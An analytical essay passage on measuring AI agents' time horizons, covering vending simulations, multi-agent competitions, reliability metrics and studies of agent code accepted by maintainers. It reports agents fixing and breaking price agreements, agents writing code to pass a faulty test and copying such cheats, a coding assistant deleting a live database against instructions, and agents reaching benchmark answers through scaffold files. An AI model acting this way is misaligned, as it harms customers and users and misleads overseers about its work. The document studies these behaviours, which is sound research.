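*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that in the spring of 2026, the average final balance was $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro, $5,940 for GPT-5.3-Codex, $6,144 for GPT-5.4 and $7,204 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. By August, Claude Opus 5 had reached $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The article gives this figure when describing the competitive version, but it may be the model's score when running a machine alone.

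Newer models do not always score higher. In May, Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) rated that model much worse than Opus 4.7. A post collected by Backlist points to an explanation in Anthropic's documentation for the model, which lists weak robustness against adversarial agents among its failures. This is a rare case of a newer model that seems to have become worse specifically at dealing with others who want to exploit it. It is only one release, and Opus 5 more than recovered from the decline.

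How good these results look depends on the baseline. On the original Vending-Bench, leading models in 2025 earned thousands of dollars, while a human had earned $844. For the second version, Epoch AI puts the result of a strong human strategy at about $63,000 a year, more than five times Opus 5's balance. A balance can't be converted into a time horizon, because every run covers the same one-year period.

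### Several agents on one street

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines in the same place and can email one another. The environment is co-adapting because each agent can respond to the others' prices. In the summer test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 competed on a busy street in San Francisco, and all three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 after the others agreed, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026).

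Suppose 300 customers split evenly between three machines at $2.15, and each agent makes $65. If one agent cuts its price by a cent and draws all the customers, it makes $192 and the others make nothing. Undercutting probably works only until the others check prices again, so its value depends on how quickly they do.

Other actors in the Arena can also make a task easier, because agents that keep to a price agreement all earn more at the customers' expense. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start such a scheme when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. A rising balance may therefore mean that models are more willing to collude, even if they are no better at running a shop.

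The changing line-ups are the main obstacle to identifying a trend. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the spring, according to the headline of Blockchain News' *GPT 5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs Vending Bench Arena*, and was still competing when Fable 5 arrived. None of the models from that contest took part in the summer one. Without a common opponent, the summer results can't show whether agents have become better at competing, for the same reason that Elo ratings need a reference population.

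### A shop with real customers

In mid-2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and took orders. Its customers were staff, who soon learned that they could talk it into discounts. The shop lost money at first because of discounts and other mistakes, according to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs Project Vend*.

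At about the same time, the best agents in the simulation were making a profit and beating the human baseline. The contrast fits the idea that customers who adapt are much harder to deal with than simulated ones. Simulated customers buy more or less depending on the price, the weather and the season, while real customers can find an argument that works on the agent and share it with colleagues.

But Project Vend can't show how much of the loss came from adaptation. The real shop ran on Claude, while other models, including Grok 4, got the top scores in the simulation. Real stock and orders also bring their own difficulties. The customers were unusual too, since people who work at an AI company have more reason than most to test what an AI shopkeeper will agree to. A fairer comparison would have the same model run the same shop twice, first with customers who follow a script and then with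 customers who can haggle.

### Why trading contests say little

Live trading contests, in which agents invest at real market prices, test how agents with small accounts handle a changing environment more than how they handle one that adapts to them. Thousands of skilled rivals take part in the market, but an agent with a small account barely moves prices, so the market hardly responds to it.

The results of short contests are also mostly luck. Suppose chance alone typically moves an agent's return 20 percentage points away from the market's in a year, and skill adds 5 points a year. Over three months, chance moves the result by about 10 points, while skill adds only 1.25. The agent's lead would take 64 years to reach two standard errors. A contest of a few months can therefore identify a disastrous trader, but it can't rank competent ones. A profit is also weak evidence of skill unless the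 agent beat an investment in the whole market.

### Cheating that spreads among colleagues

Other agents can change an agent's behaviour without opposing it or trying to help it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether they pick up cheating from one another. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

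Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent therefore either reported the bad test or submitted correct code that failed it, while a cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

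When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's code from the previous round, with code that passed the tests marked as accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents in these teams cheated without any help from the researcher. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents who saw that sentence while working alone, 30 cheated. Part of the difference between lone agents and teams therefore comes from the instructions rather than from the other agents.

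Rejecting a cheat deterred later agents less than one might expect. When a note said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. The record shows agents how to cheat as well as whether cheating is accepted, and even a rejected cheat contains code that passes the test.

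Honest agents could also influence whether others copied a cheat, if they warned them in time. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record marked as accepted.

Models differed greatly in how much an accepted cheat influenced them. Seeing a single one raised the rate of cheating from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the bad test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In this study, newer models were not consistently more or less suggestible than older ones.

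These results matter for time horizons because METR tests agents one at a time. Suppose ten agents each add a piece of code to a project, one after another. Each cheats 4% of the time if it sees only honest work and 94% of the time once the record contains an accepted cheat. The chance that nobody cheats is 66%, whether or not agents influence one another. But in projects with any cheating, that influence raises the average number of cheats from 1.2 to 5.5. This increase doesn't change how often the team succeeds if a single cheat ruins the project, but it matters a great deal if someone has to find and repair the damage.

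The numbers in this example come from problems that no honest agent could pass, so they overstate the danger in ordinary work. Cheating also didn't spread on every problem. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the code of six neighbours, it rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds on one problem. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Cheating could carry over to a new problem within a conversation. There, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. Fresh agents that took over with only written notes cheated 39% of the time, hardly more than usual.

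In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the cheat in the record, so the colleague's behavior was fixed. Agents did respond to one another's new work in the teams that built up their own record and in the large networks. Neither design compares colleagues who respond with a fixed copy of the same colleagues.

### Separating adaptation from company

Many of these studies add other actors to a task without showing how the actors' adaptation affects the agent's performance. The table sorts the studies by whether they compare the same agent with frozen and with adapting actors, and whether they cover enough generations to provide any evidence about the slope.

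| Evidence | Frozen and adapting actors compared? | Evidence on the slope |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen partners (Biswas and colleagues) | Yes, though the partners' abilities also differ | None, with one language model |
| KataGo (Tseng and colleagues) | Yes, old attackers against retrained ones | Weak, with four networks but varying attackers and search |
| Auctions and production (Zhang and colleagues) | No, all rivals adapt | None, with one model |
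| Vending-Bench 2 | No, nobody learns between runs | Several generations, but only of profit |
| Vending-Bench Arena | No, all rivals can adapt | Weak, because the line-ups change |
| Project Vend | No, only real customers | None |
| Spreading cheating (Vaid) | No, mostly planted colleagues | None, with no consistent order among models |

The two comparisons that roughly isolate adaptation both find that success can be nearly perfect with frozen actors but is far lower with adapting ones. They don't show how success with adapting actors changes as agents improve. The closest evidence on that comes from KataGo, which grew stronger between 2022 and 2024 while facing attackers trained to beat it. Its developer worked on its weakness to such attackers, yet retrained ones still won about half their games. KataGo's general strength was clearly a poor guide to its success against an opponent who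 studied it. But KataGo is not a language model, and the attackers' training differed from one version to the next.

A better test would use two copies of the same rival, one frozen and one that practises against the agent for a fixed number of games before the evaluation. Suppose an older agent wins 60% of negotiations against the frozen copy and 45% against the practised one, while a newer agent wins 80% and 60%. On METR's usual curve, with a β of 0.6, the newer agent's gain equals 1.6 doublings of the time horizon against the frozen copy but only 1.0 against the practised one. In this example, progress against the practised copy would be nearly 40% slower.

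The rival has to practise afresh on each new agent, with the same budget each time. If it had practised only on the older agent, the newer one might look robust for the same reason that KataGo did against the 2022 attacker. With several generations of agents, the rivals would also need to get harder to beat, or the newest agents would win every game. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) handle this in training by keeping an opponent fixed until their programs stop improving against it, then making the best program the next fixed opponent. They compare scores only between programs that faced the same opponent, so an evaluator who borrowed the idea would have to run some agents against successive opponents to link the scores.

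Tseng and colleagues' work suggests another measure, the amount of computation needed to train an attacker that reliably wins. This measure requires neither human completion times nor a fixed pool of opponents. For KataGo, training such an attacker often took a small fraction of the computation used to train KataGo itself. If the computation needed to defeat each new generation of agents rose as quickly as the agents' time horizons, that would be good evidence that their progress holds up against rivals who adapt.

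## How far does benchmark success carry over to deployment?

In ordinary work, an agent may face changing files, colleagues who adapt, unfamiliar code and unwritten standards all at once. Studies of deployment can show how far an agent's results fall short of its benchmark scores, but they rarely show which of these conditions causes the shortfall. The clearest evidence comes from studies that keep the work the same and change only how people judge it.

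### The same code under two standards

METR (2025) took 18 issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each one, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted every issue in a private copy of the code from before the maintainers resolved it. METR then ran the maintainers' tests, which the agent hadn't seen, on the agent's work.

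The agent passed all the tests for an issue 38% of the time, with a 95% interval of 19% to 57%. METR's researchers also read one attempt at each of 15 issues and judged that all 15 attempts needed substantial extra work before the project could accept them.

Four of the 15 attempts passed the tests. One of these still had a fault in its main function, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make such an attempt acceptable, about a third of the time the original work took. The agent had therefore done a useful part of the job, though the estimates are rough and don't come from the maintainers. Both projects are large and have strict standards, so agents may do better where untidy code is acceptable.

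In a larger comparison, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automatic tests to score repairs to real open-source software. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches (proposed changes to the code) by five models and 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. METR didn't tell them which patches came from an AI.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much such judgements vary, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The agents' adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below their test score.

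Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write tests to check one particular solution, so the tests may reject others that work. This seems to matter little here. METR had maintainers review patches that had failed the tests on 27 issues, and only one of those issues had a valid patch among them.

We can roughly estimate how much the stricter standard shortens time horizons. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60% of issues and maintainers accept its work on 36%. On METR's usual curve, with a β of 0.6, its horizon under the maintainers' standard is about a third of its horizon under the tests. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, agents would make up the difference in about six months.

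It is less clear whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year less than test scores did (standard error 5.5). Some of this difference would appear even if the maintainers' stricter standard shortened every agent's horizon by the same factor. For example, suppose test scores rose from 40% to 75% over the 15 months between the oldest and newest models. If the stricter standard cut every horizon to 28% of its length, acceptance would rise from 18% to 50%, which is 2.5 points a year less than the rise in test scores. The measured difference is 1.3 standard errors above 2.5 points, so it doesn't rule out horizons growing at the same rate under both standards.

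The difference also depends on which data METR includes. If METR counts only models that were the best when they were released, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. It appears in two of the three projects but not in scikit-learn. METR calls the evidence for slower growth weak.

The reasons for rejecting patches give some grounds for optimism. Claude Opus 4's patches were hardly more acceptable overall than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of them passed the tests and failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality. Agents therefore got better at something the tests don't measure, though only after their test results had improved.

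Neither study let agents respond to a review, whereas human developers usually get comments and try again. METR thinks that feedback or better instructions could solve many of the problems, in which case other actors would make the agent's work easier. A fairer comparison would measure how long agents and people take to produce an accepted patch, including every round of review.

### Newcomers and insiders

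Agents also know the work less well than the people they might replace. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on METR's own software, so using the maintainers' times would shorten agents' horizons there by the same factor. At the recent doubling time, agents would need 8 to 15 months to make up the difference.

METR's holistic study suggests that the penalty can be much smaller elsewhere. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, measured by how long tasks take people new to the code. The issues in the holistic study took the projects' own maintainers 1.3 hours on average. METR's usual curve would predict a pass rate of about 16% if newcomers had needed five times as long as the maintainers, and 6% if they had needed 18 times as long. The agent actually passed the tests 38% of the time.

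The two projects discuss their work in public and document their code well. METR's staff read all the issues and judged that none required private knowledge. Work on METR's own software probably relied more on what colleagues remembered or had told one another. An agent new to a project may therefore be at less of a disadvantage when more of what insiders know is written down where it can read it.

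The insider's advantage could also change with the length of the job, which would affect the slope of the trend. Suppose a newcomer needs 10 hours to learn some code and then works as fast as an insider. A job that takes the insider one hour takes the newcomer 11, and a job that takes the insider 40 hours takes the newcomer 50. If an agent's horizon grows from 11 to 50 hours by newcomers' times, it has doubled about 2.2 times. By insiders' times, the same agent's horizon has grown from 1 to 40 hours, or about 5.3 doublings. In this example, missing context matters less as jobs get longer. It would matter more if longer projects depended more on old conversations that nobody wrote down.

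### How reliable is a 50% horizon?

Few employers would delegate work to an agent that fails half the time, unless they could check the result easily. An agent's 80% horizon is several times shorter than its 50% horizon because human time only roughly predicts how hard a task is for an agent. Tasks that take humans equally long vary in difficulty for the agent, so it reaches 80% only on tasks so short that few of them are hard for it. If human time predicted difficulty better, METR's curve of success rate against task length would be steeper. If the curve's slope, β, rose from 0.6 to 1, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon, 2^(1.39/β), would fall from about five to 2.6.

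The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same rate, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the two aren't fully independent estimates, as one of the original paper's main authors explained for METR in January 2026. Both come from the same fitted curve, which has only two adjustable numbers and so can't fit the easy and hard ends separately. Improvement on very long tasks can flatten the whole curve and so shorten an agent's 80% horizon.

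The 80% horizon is also more sensitive than the 50% horizon to how researchers fit the curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's original horizons were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) quotes METR's figures from March 2026, when METR corrected a fitting mistake, as about 55 and 20 minutes. The 50% horizon barely changed, while the 80% horizon grew by about a third. Zhao cites an analysis by Jonas Moss in which the 80% horizon changes about tenfold depending on whether it describes a typical task of a given length or the average over easy and hard tasks of that length.

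The January post estimates that METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length to measure a 99% horizon. An agent that truly succeeds 99% of the time would fail only about three of them. If another 1% of the tasks were broken, the agent would appear to succeed 98% of the time at every length, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. Yet some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes are serious and hard to spot.

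Running each task several times shows whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time, which its average success rate doesn't show. The measure pass^k is the probability that k separate runs of a task all succeed. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of runs. One always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest, so its pass^8 is 60%. The other has a 60% chance on every task, so its pass^8 is 1.7%. A firm could give the first agent the tasks it can do and keep the others for people, but it couldn't divide the work that way with the second.

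Real agents fall between these extremes. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which succeeded in 61% of its attempts at simulated customer-service tasks but solved only 25% of the tasks in all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved 2% of them all eight times.

Merlet Echavarría finds that requiring an agent to succeed in four out of four runs shortens its time horizon on METR's tasks by a factor of 2.3 to 2.4. At the recent doubling time, that is a delay of four to five months. Zhao's estimates for the newer task suite imply a factor of about 2.5 for the typical model, but only 2.0 for the typical model with a horizon of at least 100 minutes. Stronger agents may therefore be relatively more consistent, but Zhao doesn't draw this conclusion because the difference could come from where METR's tasks fall on each model's curve.

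### Is reliability improving as fast as accuracy?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that success on a benchmark isn't enough to show that an agent will be reliable in deployment. They tested 14 models, released over about 18 months, on 165 general research tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools and made some tool calls fail. They also asked the agents how confident they were in their answers.

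Their overall reliability score is the average of three scores between 0 and 1:

- Consistency covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar resources.
- Robustness is the share of an agent's normal accuracy that it keeps after a disruption.
- Predictability reflects how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results.

Accuracy rose steadily across the models, while reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* has since added newer models and shows the same pattern. The newer models were clearly more accurate, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The Princeton team also found that agents could sometimes reach GAIA's answers through files in the scaffold or on websites, and has blocked the routes it found.

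However, a flat consistency score doesn't mean that agents are no more dependable. After correcting a mistake in the original formula, the team scores the consistency of outcomes on a task as

consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always fails is therefore perfectly consistent. One that succeeds in 10% of runs and one that succeeds in 90% both score 0.64, but their chances of succeeding five times in a row are nearly zero and 59%. The researchers deliberately separate reliability from ability in this way. An employer who wants to know whether the work will get done every time needs a measure that combines them, such as pass^k.

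Agents' reliability has recently improved fast on at least one benchmark. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Success in single runs rose from 46% with GPT-5.2 to 58% with GPT-6 Astra, while the estimated chance of succeeding in all 20 runs rose from 12% to 47%. GPT-5.6 Sol was in between on the 20-run measure, at 22%. If the usual curve applies to both measures, the single-run horizon doubled 0.8 times and the horizon for succeeding in all 20 runs doubled 3.2 times.

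Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is less dependable. It solved 94% of the tasks at least once, but its chance of solving a task 20 times out of 20 was only 18%. Someone who has to use the first answer would prefer GPT-6 Astra, though they might prefer Kimi K3 if they could try repeatedly and recognise a good answer.

In Rabanser and colleagues' disruption tests, the six agents with the best overall reliability scores kept at least 94% of their accuracy when tools failed or changed format, but only 84% to 95% when the researchers reworded the instructions. An error from a tool signals that the agent should try again, but a silent change, such as the reversed rule in AdaExploreBench, gives no such signal.

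Averages can also hide rare disasters. Rabanser and colleagues cite a July 2025 incident in which a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding such changes. They leave the severity of failures out of the overall score because an agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of runs shouldn't get credit for the other 99%.

### Trials with working developers

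METR's randomised trial in early 2025 measured people working with AI, so it is a less direct test of what agents can do alone. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do in their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%.

The slowdown in the trial was surprising because many of the tasks took about an hour, which was roughly Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon. The holistic study, which used issues from the same trial, helps explain the result. METR estimated that the agent's attempts, including those that failed the tests, would take 42 minutes on average to fix, while the original work took 78 minutes. Starting from the agent's attempt therefore saves a developer time only if writing instructions, waiting and reviewing take less than 36 minutes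 in total. If they take 51 minutes, the job takes 19% longer. The developers in the trial may have worked differently, but an agent can produce useful code and still slow its user down.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these results unreliable, although they suggest progress.

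Developers had come to depend on AI, which skewed METR's trial. Some wouldn't take part if they had to do half their work without it, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

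METR believes AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but says its data are only very weak evidence of how much. Even a precise estimate of the speed-up would be hard to convert into a time horizon. According to METR's January post, an agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer.

Records of finished work don't depend on who volunteers for a study. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes that developers merged into the public code of OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, between April 2025 and June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor merged changes estimated to require more than 24 hours of such work in total.

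These contributors worked in live code that others were editing, so their setting was closer to a changing environment than SWE-bench is. But a day's output can consist of many short tasks, and the developers could supervise and correct their agents. The record therefore shows that people can get a great deal of work out of agents in code that others are also editing, but not how long an agent could continue there alone.

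### Real commissions with fixed briefs

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real, paid freelance projects. People judge whether each result is at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

On METR's usual curve, a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% corresponds to about 5.5 doublings of the time horizon in a little over a year, or one every two to two and a half months. That would be faster than the recent trend on METR's static tasks. The conversion is very rough, because small errors in a score near 0% change the result a lot and nobody has shown that the curve fits these projects. Task length may also not predict success on freelance work, since it seems not to on SWE-Lancer's programming jobs. Still, the rise makes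 it hard to argue that agents aren't improving at work that a program can't grade.

The index uses real commissions, but their briefs are fixed, so the agent doesn't face a client who changes their mind after seeing a draft or a supplier who raises prices halfway through. Human judges make the index less like an ordinary benchmark, but its environment is as static as that of most of METR's tasks.

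### Where the gap comes from

At least four things could explain why agents do worse at work than on benchmarks. They may lack context, miss unstated standards, succeed too inconsistently, or struggle when the environment or other people change. The table shows which of these explanations each kind of evidence can distinguish from the others.

| Evidence | What it can isolate | What it can't show |
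|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests and human review of the same code | The effect of a fuller standard | How agents respond to feedback or change |
| Contractors and maintainers on the same issues | The value of context to people | How much agents would gain from the same context |
| Repeated runs of the same task | Reliability under fixed conditions | Whether the conditions at work stay fixed |
| Tasks with and without AI | The overall effect on developers' time | Which of the four reasons explains it |
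| Remote Labor Index | None of the four | How agents handle clients who change their minds |

Even the clearest of these comparisons doesn't fully establish why the agents' patches fell short. The agents may have been unable to write better code, or may have failed to infer that the project expected documentation and tests. METR suspects that better instructions would help a lot. Running the same agents with and without a full list of the project's standards would show how much.

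None of the evidence isolates the effects of a changing environment or of other actors. SWE-bench uses old copies of code that don't change. The developer trials took place in live projects, but colleagues could edit the code whether or not METR allowed AI on a task, so comparing the two conditions doesn't show how much those edits hindered an agent.

Maintainers rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even though nothing had changed while the agents worked. So if agents perform worse than expected in a busy company, a forecaster can't assume that the changing environment is the cause. An evaluator could test whether it is by randomly assigning issues to a frozen or live copy of the repository, with the same reviewers and instructions for both.

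### A constant delay or a growing divide?

Agents' performance on real work may lag behind their benchmark performance but follow the same trend. METR raised this possibility in the holistic study, after seeing the agent make decent but incomplete progress on documentation, tests and style. Agents could be improving at these skills as fast as at writing working code, but from a lower starting point. This view fits the original time-horizon paper's comparison of messier and cleaner tasks, the rise in the Remote Labor Index and the improvement in Claude's code quality.

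Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) disagree. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. Their project CRUX tests agents on long, messy tasks, including AI research. In its first round, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that the leading agents produced. METR's November tests of judgement also support this view.

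Developers train models heavily on automatically graded tasks, which could explain such a divide. METR suggests the gap may close if AI judges can provide equally useful training signals for subjective work. If models instead learn to satisfy the judge without doing better work, scores will rise but the gap will remain.

The rejected papers are stronger evidence that a gap exists than that it is growing. A test that every agent fails can't show whether newer agents are getting closer to passing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations, which could reveal a trend. Until then, the Remote Labor Index is better evidence on whether the gap is growing, at least for work with a clear brief. Research may be different, because the agent also has to choose a question worth answering.

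Kapoor and colleagues also expect organisations to adapt more slowly than AI improves. A company may take years to change how it approves work or assigns responsibility, however good the agents are. Slow adoption is therefore weak evidence that agents can't do the work.

The two views can also be reconciled. Suppose agents reach every horizon in real work six months after reaching it on benchmarks. If horizons double every seven months, the benchmark horizon is 1.8 times as long as the real-work horizon at any given moment. If progress speeds up to a doubling every 3.6 months, it becomes 3.2 times as long. Comparing the two horizons at the same moment would therefore show a widening gap, even though comparing the dates at which agents reach each milestone would show a constant lag.
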